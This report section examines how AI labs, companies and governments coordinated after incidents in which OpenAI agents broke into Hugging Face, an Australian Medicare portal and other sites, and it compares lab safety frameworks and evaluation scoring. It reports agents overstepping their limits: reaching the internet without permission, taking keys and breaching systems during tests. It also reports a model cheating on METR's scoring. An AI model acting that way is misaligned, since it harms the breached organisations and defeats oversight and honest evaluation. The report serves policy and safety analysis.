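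Hugging Face advises companies to vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. A team could test its tools in an afternoon by giving them the logs of an old attack.

An intruder could also use access arranged in advance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems took dozens of keys to outside services. If one of those keys had unlocked an unfiltered frontier model, the agents could have used that model. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping the access switched off until a named person at the recipient company requests it through a separate channel.

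Somebody also has to pay for better defences. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This would charge a lab according to the risk it creates, although nothing obliged OpenAI to agree.

### The Medicare portal

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

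On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the delays. The table gives Australian dates.

| Who did not know | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Australian government | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| The government, although OpenAI knew | 12 August, or earlier, to 10 September | At least 29 days |
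| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials, although OpenAI had emailed the agency that runs the portal | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its agents' past activity. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, Services Australia.

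Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The company has since concluded that it is better to pass on partial information, and it promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI had shown in July that it could move quickly, when it told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day they arose. But it had far more to sort through in August, when its review covered billions of agent runs. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

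The wait mattered even though the agent had taken little of value, because the government could not fix a weakness it did not know about. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so a criminal might have found the same weakness during those weeks.

The government added a smaller delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on a Thursday to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and began to verify the weakness the following Monday. An auditor had already recommended that the government consider arrangements to give Services Australia timely notice when third parties suffer data breaches involving Medicare numbers and similar identifiers. The same audit criticised the agency's reporting because 117 of its 165 notices to the privacy regulator had taken 50 days or more, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers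 to rein in data breach exposure*. This slowness may mean that the agency is also badly organised to receive warnings.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. By then the government had set up a taskforce and begun a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. The first public account again needed correcting. Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared entirely normal, but by the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

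### Incidents at other labs

Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran tests that reached real organisations. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three of them during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

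Google's Gemini reportedly got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The claim comes from a passing mention in a regional Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which calls it the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest incident appears to be older. The report doesn't name the companies or anyone who ran the test for Google, so it is weak evidence about what went wrong.

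Both sets of incidents began before the attack on Hugging Face, so an early warning from either lab could have helped OpenAI. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether agents behaving strangely in a hacking test were dangerous enough to stop. They might have decided differently if they had known that a rival's test had recently reached real companies. A lab could have given that warning in a sentence or two without revealing trade secrets.

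But a lab can only share what it has noticed. The incidents at Anthropic began in April and became public at the end of July. How much of that delay came from failing to detect the incidents, rather than failing to notify others, depends on when Anthropic found them. The same is true for Google. All three labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them used it to warn the others.

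A warning is most useful to labs that hire the same contractor to set up their tests, because one mistake can affect all of them. The contractor is also best placed to warn them, since it knows which clients have the same setup. But a confidentiality clause could easily stop it from telling one lab about another's incident. Labs could agree in advance that a contractor may tell other clients about a fault in the setup without naming the lab where it was found.

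Outsiders sometimes noticed OpenAI's incidents before OpenAI did. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity. The civil society group needed no access to the lab to correct this failure of attribution, because the agents had left traces in public.

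### What coordination could have changed

The next table sorts the three best-documented cases by kind of failure. It lists the early signs at OpenAI separately because the company could have acted on them before the attack on Hugging Face.

| | Detect | Attribute | Notify | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early signs at OpenAI** | Succeeded in late May and on 27 June | Succeeded, since staff traced the June alert to a test | Failed inside OpenAI | Failed, since the test continued in June and testing resumed on 7 July |
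| **Attack on Hugging Face** | Succeeded at Hugging Face; failed at OpenAI until 19 July | Failed until 20 July | Succeeded at both companies | Succeeded at Hugging Face; came late at OpenAI |
| **Medicare portal** | Failed for up to 54 days | Succeeded, since OpenAI found the incident in its own records | Failed at OpenAI, and for a further nine days inside the government | Succeeded once senior officials knew |

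Better communication between OpenAI and Hugging Face after 16 July could have connected the two companies' accounts of events sooner, though it would not have prevented the theft, which was over by then. Hugging Face's notice contained no technical traces, such as the names of servers or user accounts that the attacker had used. If Hugging Face had sent these to its larger customers, OpenAI might have recognised its own server on 17 July, provided that Hugging Face had already found the name. Hugging Face may have had good reasons to withhold these details during an investigation. OpenAI would have benefited most from the extra time, because its agents gained administrator access to part of its own research network on 19 July.

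OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand that the agents were also coordinating with one another. No agreement with another lab or a government would have fixed this failure. Even a prompt report to a regulator would have required someone at OpenAI to first recognise that the observation was important.

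OpenAI has since written rules on who must respond to such signs and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible when responders don't know what is happening. It might not have helped on 27 June, when they correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how dangerous it was. To prevent misjudgements like that, OpenAI needs the other part of its plan, a list of behaviours that require escalation even if they occur in a test.

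OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

OpenAI could also have warned Hugging Face in May, if it had noticed that its agents were already using credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public. A warning might have led Hugging Face to search its site for other exposed credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 more in a public dataset there, and the attack began the next day.

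In the Medicare case, a direct line between labs and governments could have shortened the last nine days. The 29 days before that depended on OpenAI's decision to wait. A legal deadline that starts when a company first suspects an incident would have shortened that period, but not the first 54 days. Services Australia could have shortened those by monitoring the portal better, and OpenAI by monitoring its agents better.

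Several things worked well. Hugging Face published its notice within three days of the end of the attack, although it did not know who was responsible and the news was embarrassing. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility one day after making the connection, contributed to Hugging Face's account and later published a report unflattering to itself. Delangue said early on that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which probably helped the two companies work together.

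The smoothest coordination was between OpenAI and JFrog. OpenAI reported the first flaw in JFrog's software one day after opening a security incident, then helped JFrog reproduce the later ones and check the fixes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Software companies have spent decades working out how to report a flaw, whom to tell and when to publish, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling a foreign government that an agent had broken into one of that government's websites, so it wrote to a public tip inbox.

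## Do labs and governments measure and classify risk in the same way?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. They set different thresholds and sometimes use the same word for different things, and governments use still other definitions. Test results also depend on the scoring method. In June 2026, one model's result changed more than twentyfold depending on how the testers scored attempts in which it had cheated. A ministry told that a model is "below the threshold" therefore learns little unless it also knows which threshold and which test were used.

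### Thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas of concern. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's reports on individual models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a Critical Capability Level for severe harm that covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. In April 2026 the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level.

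The table paraphrases these thresholds and takes its wording for High from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: High** | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Puts safeguards in place before release |
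| **OpenAI: Critical** | Open an unprecedented new route to severe harm | Also puts safeguards in place during development |
| **Anthropic: CB-1** | Significantly help people with, say, a science degree to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keeps up its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and security against theft |
| **Anthropic: CB-2** | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | Extends these protections to more uses and shares likely threats and policy advice with policymakers |
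| **Google: Tracked** | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before release |
| **Google: Critical** | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Also writes a safety case, and should secure the weights to "Security Level 2+" |

Google's Critical level is about actors with modest resources, so its nearest equivalents are OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1. An official who hears that one company's model is Critical and another's is High could easily think the first is more dangerous.

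The labs also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, with the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a team completes a task 10% of the time with search engines, 25% with the AI of 2023 and 45% with a new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points by OpenAI's or Google's baseline but only 20 by Anthropic's. Fixed baselines are still a good idea, because if a lab compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements might never cross a threshold.

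A threshold can also change while keeping its name. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, a model has had to be capable of replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up such a team without replacing its specialist might meet the old definition and not the new one. Anyone comparing two of Anthropic's assessments therefore needs to check their dates.

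Security is easier to compare, because Anthropic and Google both refer to the scale for protecting model weights created by RAND, a US research organisation. Google's Level 2+ is meant to resist insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 across the industry for models that reach CB-2, though it doesn't promise to meet that level alone.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

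Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic does have cyber safeguards, and its filters were among those that blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. But it has not published a level of hacking ability at which it promises to do more.

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations. It is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September 2026.

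Google has one cyber risk level, which covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. It recommends the same Level 2+ security for these models as for biology. Google thinks powerful states could be interested in a stolen model of this kind, but that automated defences would make stricter, more expensive security unnecessary.

OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, although it expects the model weights to be secure before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so a rule about release would not have covered it. But Google has a separate level for models that can evade basic oversight, and that level covers risky internal use.

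### Who decides, and on what evidence

None of the three frameworks gives a test score at which a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework does not give details of its capability tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a Critical level, but its framework contains no figures for them.

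It is also unclear how certain a lab must be before it classifies a model as reaching a risk threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It needed more tests before saying three weeks later that the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "meets", and a government would want to know which one a lab is using.

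The classification can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A lab therefore has a financial reason to want a model to fall just below the threshold, and all three companies make the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide. At Google, an internal governance body does. OpenAI's safety advisory group may review decisions, with oversight from a board committee, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

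OpenAI may soon change its thresholds too, since Constantin reported in August that it was rewriting its framework. It appears not to have released a new version by early December. In November, OpenAI described reviewing safety between the stages of a model's development and using safety cases, which brings its practice closer to Google's.

### One test report and three sets of duties

Suppose all three labs have equally capable models and receive the same test report, with one result in biology and one in hacking.

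In the biology test, 40 people with science degrees try to make a harmless stand-in for a known toxin. Two of the 20 people with only a search engine succeed, compared with nine of the 20 who also have the model without its safeguards. Experts estimate that an attack with the real toxin could kill about 80 people. In the hacking test, the model breaks into a copy of the control system that dozens of electricity companies use. It finds two previously unknown flaws and exploits them without human guidance.

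The table also shows what would happen if the biology test had involved a germ that could kill 80,000 people.

| Result | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxin, about 80 deaths** | Probably High: safeguards before release | Probably below CB-1: no new duty | Probably Tracked: safeguards and a risk assessment before release |
| **Germ, about 80,000 deaths** | High: safeguards before release | Probably CB-1: protections against misuse and theft | Probably Critical: the same as for Tracked, plus a safety case and Level 2+ security |
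| **Control system** | High or Critical: if Critical, safeguards during development too | No matching threshold | Critical, if the harm would be severe: a safety case before release and Level 2+ security |

The labs classify the toxin differently because they don't treat the scale of harm in the same way. OpenAI's wording for High in biology sets no minimum number of deaths, though the company could argue that 80 deaths are too few to meet its general definition, which refers to severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while California's SB 53 uses it for a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The toxin could therefore be a catastrophic risk under California law but not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic knows about this mismatch and deals with the law in a separate document.

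Anthropic's model would probably have the protections anyway. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, the company judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had likely crossed CB-1.

The labs could also disagree about the statistics. If the model made no difference, a gap as large as that between two successes and nine would arise by chance about 3% of the time. One lab may find this convincing while another may want a larger trial first, and both would be following their frameworks.

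In the case of the control system, OpenAI would have to decide whether one product used in dozens of companies counts as "many" well-protected systems. If it does, OpenAI would need safeguards for its own researchers' work with the model. Google could continue internal development once it had secured the model's weights. Anthropic has no cyber threshold to guide its decision, but it writes that it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even in cases its commitments do not cover.

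The electricity companies would probably care most about who tells them about the flaws, and the thresholds do little to determine that. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This clause would no longer apply if Google decided that its safeguards had dealt with the risk, even though the control system would still have the flaws. Anthropic's plan to share information about threats with policymakers applies to CB-2, so this result would not trigger it.

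### A study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

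Companies could close much of the gap by adopting each other's best practices. One that did so on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% in governance, where the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning, and many important promises were qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". Google's current clause on informing governments is similarly qualified. The company only "aims" to share information, and only where this would help safety, so a ministry could not base an emergency plan on receiving that warning.

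Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors. Google, for example, considers whether another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it brings back the weakest-link problem if each lab can justify a release by pointing to a laxer competitor.

The scores measure only whether a company's written framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, also helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on, so another team might have chosen different criteria. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since the study, and Anthropic's no longer contains the pledge to pause.

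Vague wording may also be legally safer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are easier to identify when a company has promised a specific test by a specific date rather than "appropriate measures".

### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum for government testing institutes to compare their methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the new name to a greater emphasis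 on rigorous and comparable measurement, and reports that the United Kingdom now coordinates the network.

The members have also tested models together. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* describes one exercise on evaluating language models in different languages and a later one on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists participants from every member except the United States and analyses eight languages separately, including French, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu, so a government cannot assume that another country's test results hold for its own citizens.

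The report on the exercise also analyses how prompt variations and bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers used in the tests, affected the cyber results. Either could give two teams different scores for the same model. Several teams running the same exercise are more likely to notice such problems than one team working alone.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its most useful recommendation is that evaluators always score answers in the same way. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

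Evaluators should also record their settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on, and keep full logs. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. With 100 questions, they might check a few by hand, use roughly 70 to 80 to adjust the prompts and keep the rest for the final score. If an AI system grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

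### How counting rules change a score

Evaluators who score the same work differently can get very different results. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours (over six working weeks), depending on how it scored cheating.

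For example, suppose the model attempts ten tasks of equal length. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Are tasks of this length within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | No |
| Leave it out | 4 of 7, or 57% | Yes |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Yes |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a model can do the task legitimately. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a dangerous skill, and a security agency shouldn't record that only as a failure. METR did not consider its figures robust, and publishing all three was more informative than choosing one. NAAIMES recommends cutting off unnecessary internet access and scanning transcripts for cheating, but it does not settle how to score a cheated attempt.

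A model's test score can depend on the software used to run it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, with the standard software of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score better shows what the model can do with the right support, which is usually more important for a dangerous capability because an attacker will also look for the best set-up.

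How evaluators score repeated attempts can change a result just as much. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a hacking task, the attempts are independent, and a team tries each of many tasks five times. The average success rate is 30%. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, the score is about 83%. If the model must succeed in most of its attempts, the score is about 16%. NAAIMES asks evaluators to choose a method that fits their purpose and to document it.

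The guidance leaves out most of the evidence that would decide the labs' thresholds. It covers automated tests of capabilities but excludes studies of how much a model helps people, such as the trial with 40 science graduates, and tests of agents, such as the break-in to the control system. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

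Tests of agents will be harder to standardise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that each step from a single model to a system of several agents adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research adds that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific setting. Two institutes could therefore agree on a model's test results and both be wrong about how it behaves in the real world.

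### Useful variety and misleading labels

Requiring everyone to use the same test would be a mistake because it would hide problems with that test. If two institutes ask different questions about the same ability and the model scores 30% and 32%, both can be more confident in their results. If it scores 30% and 75%, one test may have a bug, or the model may have seen the questions during training.

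Governments therefore have good reason to keep their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one that Scale AI developed with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers. The best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

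The High, CB-1 and Critical thresholds depend on what a person could do with a model's help, so a score of 67% does not show whether a model has reached any of them. Someone can answer chemistry questions well without being able to make a weapon. The test is useful for comparing models and finding weak safeguards, but a score of 67% does not mean a 67% chance of disaster.

Differences between evaluators are mostly harmless when readers can see them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks labs to admit several organisations and encourage them to publish where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving readers enough information to understand a result and use it responsibly. Some details, such as working methods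 for getting round safeguards, have to stay secret, but evaluators can usually disclose the baseline, the scoring rule and the state of the safeguards.

The danger is greatest when the person who has to act receives only a label. An electricity company that is given only the rating "High", or only a success rate, cannot tell from that alone which of its systems is at risk.

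## When does coordination without shared standards fail?

Actors with different thresholds and tests can still coordinate. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, did not need a common definition of an incident to find out that they were investigating the same attack. Knowing when actors can coordinate without shared standards is useful because those standards take time to write.

### Four things to share

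A standard can cover vocabulary, measurement, thresholds for action, or procedures. The table gives an example of each for the lab whose model can break into electricity companies' control systems.

| Kind of standard | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | "Contained" means that nobody is still running a copy of the model | The utilities relax while customers are still running copies |
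| **Measurement** | A success rate is the share of single attempts that succeed | The lab reports 30% and a security agency 83% for the same model, because the agency allows five attempts |
| **Threshold for action** | Everyone warns the utilities once a model gets into a copy of their control system | The lab waits for stronger evidence while the agency would already have acted |
| **Procedure** | The lab phones each utility's duty engineer before it publishes anything | The warning sits in an inbox that nobody reads at night |

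Actors can share a unit of measurement without agreeing on thresholds. Two hospitals may both measure temperature in Celsius while one treats 38.0 degrees as a fever and the other 38.5. A government that asks labs for "common standards" may start a long argument about thresholds when a common unit would have been enough.

### What can stand in for a standard

The simplest substitute for shared standards is translation, which means converting one actor's terms into another's. This works well for units, because a pound of force is always about 4.45 newtons, but it fails when the other actor has no equivalent term. For example, OpenAI has thresholds for hacking ability and Anthropic has none.

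Liaison staff work inside another organisation, or alongside its people, and explain what each side means. Unlike a written conversion, they can answer questions nobody foresaw. But each of them can be in only one place at a time. New York's Office of Emergency Management planned to gather liaisons from the city's agencies at its headquarters during a crisis. According to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the headquarters was in the World Trade Center complex and had no back-up site when its staff had to evacuate on 11 September 2001.

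With mutual recognition, one actor accepts another's decision without converting it. A visitor can drive in France on a British licence although the two countries' driving tests differ. Similarly, a government could accept another country's finding that a model is dangerous without repeating the test. This saves work, but it requires trust, and if one institute wrongly clears a model, every country that accepts its decision repeats the mistake. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

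The last substitute for shared standards is the boundary object, something flexible enough for each group to interpret in its own way but stable enough to remain the same thing for everyone. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) used the term to explain how very different people built up the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. According to the introductory guide *Boundary Objects*, they included the director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers. A trapper could see a dead animal as income, and the director could see it as evidence about evolution. They didn't have to agree, because the same labelled specimen served both.

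An incident timeline could serve as a boundary object for frontier AI. An engineer would read it for the cause, a lawyer for liability and a utility for the name of the affected product. But the museum also relied on standards. The director taught collectors how to preserve and label what they caught, and a specimen without a date and place would have been nearly useless to him. A timeline needs at least a common clock. Boundary objects also suit work that people can do separately and at their own pace, since neither a specimen nor a timeline specifies what two groups should do together in the next ten minutes.

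### Two labs and two scales

A simple game explains part of why people struggle to agree on shared standards, even useful ones. Suppose two labs want to warn each other about incidents. Lab A rates incidents on a five-point scale and Lab B on a three-point scale. Either scale would work, but switching costs money, so each lab prefers its own. The table shows what they gain, with A's gain first.

| | B uses A's scale | B uses B's scale |
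|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's scale** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's scale** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Suppose the labs choose separately, and neither knows whether the other will give way. If they behave alike, the only stable pattern is for each to keep its own scale two-thirds of the time. Each lab then expects 1.33 whether it keeps its scale (4 × 1/3) or switches (2 × 2/3), so it has no reason to change its behaviour. The scales match only 44% of the time. Either lab would do better by giving way while the other kept its scale, since it would then get 2.

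Talking before they choose makes the labs more likely to settle on the same scale, but the chance stays below two-thirds however many rounds of announcements they make. Suppose each lab first announces which scale it will use. If the announcements agree, the labs follow them, and if not, they choose as they would have without talking. Each lab now does best to announce its own scale 80% of the time in the hope that the other will yield, and the chance of a match rises to about 62%. A second round adds only another four percentage points, because a lab that expects another chance to talk is more likely to insist on its own scale in the first.

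Real negotiators can take turns or pay each other, so they will often do better than this. They can also use a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons outside the game. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. For the labs, the focal point might be a scale already required by law in a large market, even if neither lab likes it much.

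A trusted convener can create a focal point. If somebody both labs trust tosses a coin to choose a scale and announces the result, each lab can expect a gain of 3, more than any amount of talk would bring. The convener needs no power to punish, because A gains by following the announcement once it expects B to follow it. But if B suspects that the convener favours A, B may ignore the announcement, and A may ignore it too because it expects B to.

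A convener's announcement only works while both labs lose from a mismatch. Suppose instead that each lab gains 3 by keeping its own scale when the other does the same, because it can then rate its own incidents as minor. Adopting the other lab's scale still brings only 2, so both labs keep their own, whatever the convener announces. This harms the electricity companies, which receive two sets of warnings they cannot compare. Trust in the convener does not solve this problem, because somebody has to change what the labs gain.

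### How translation grows

Labs that define terms differently can still translate between their definitions, but the number of translations needed grows quickly as more labs take part. If *n* labs each have their own definition of "serious incident", they need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise translations. With a common reference definition, each lab needs only one translation, from its own definition to the reference.

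| Actors | Mappings with private definitions only | Mappings with one common reference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 |
| 24 | 276 | 24 |

Three actors save nothing by agreeing on a shared reference, because they need three mappings between their definitions either way. Twelve actors need 12 mappings with a reference and up to 66 without one, though the number is lower if some pairs never exchange anything. A reference saves even more work on upkeep. When one of the 12 changes its definition, only that actor has to revise its mapping to the reference. Without a reference, the other 11 all have to revise their mappings to the changed definition. If all 12 change their definitions once a year, that makes 132 revisions instead of 12.

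A message translated through the common reference is more likely to lose its meaning than one translated directly, because it passes through two mappings instead of one. If each mapping preserves the meaning 95% of the time and the errors are independent, two mappings preserve it about 90% of the time. Two actors that exchange urgent warnings every week might want to keep a direct mapping as well.

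### Six conditions for failure

There are six conditions under which these substitutes might plausibly break down:

- **Little time:** nobody can stop to ask what a message means.
- **Tightly linked actions:** one actor's output goes straight into another's work.
- **Many parties:** there are too many definitions to translate.
- **One word that triggers different acts:** everyone hears the same instruction and does something different.
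- **Gains from self-serving interpretation:** an actor benefits by reading a term in its own favour.
- **Claims that nobody can check:** a mistake or a lie survives because nobody compares it with the facts.

The historical cases below come from spaceflight, emergency services, nuclear power and computer security. They provide better evidence on some conditions than on others.

### The spacecraft with two units

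In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin in Denver built the spacecraft and operated it day to day, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculated its path. Whenever the orbiter fired its small thrusters, ground software estimated the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

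The file gave the push in pound-seconds, but the navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds, so they treated a push of 10 pound-seconds as 10 newton-seconds when it was really 44.5. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the thruster firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, so the small errors added up. The orbiter was meant to pass 226 km above Mars. An hour before arrival, the navigators calculated a height of as little as 110 km. The actual height was probably 57 km, and the orbiter needed at least 80 km to survive.

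The two teams had a standard, a written specification that required newton-seconds, but the programmers had not followed it, and nobody seems to have tested the whole chain from the thruster data to the calculated path. The specification may have made things worse because the navigators trusted it, whereas if the teams had never agreed on a unit, somebody would probably have asked which one the data used.

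They also had plenty of time. For four months the files were unusable because of other errors, but within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators saw signs that something was wrong. They discussed it by email instead of using the project's formal process for reporting anomalies. This was hard to check, because most of the push was at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, where their tracking could hardly detect it. But the orbiter was calculating the effect of each firing in the right units and sending the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

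NASA (2009) attributed the loss to a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. The 1999 investigators suggested, among other things, that a navigator on the next Mars mission should sit with the engineers who controlled the spacecraft, in effect adding a liaison officer to a written standard.

### One order to evacuate

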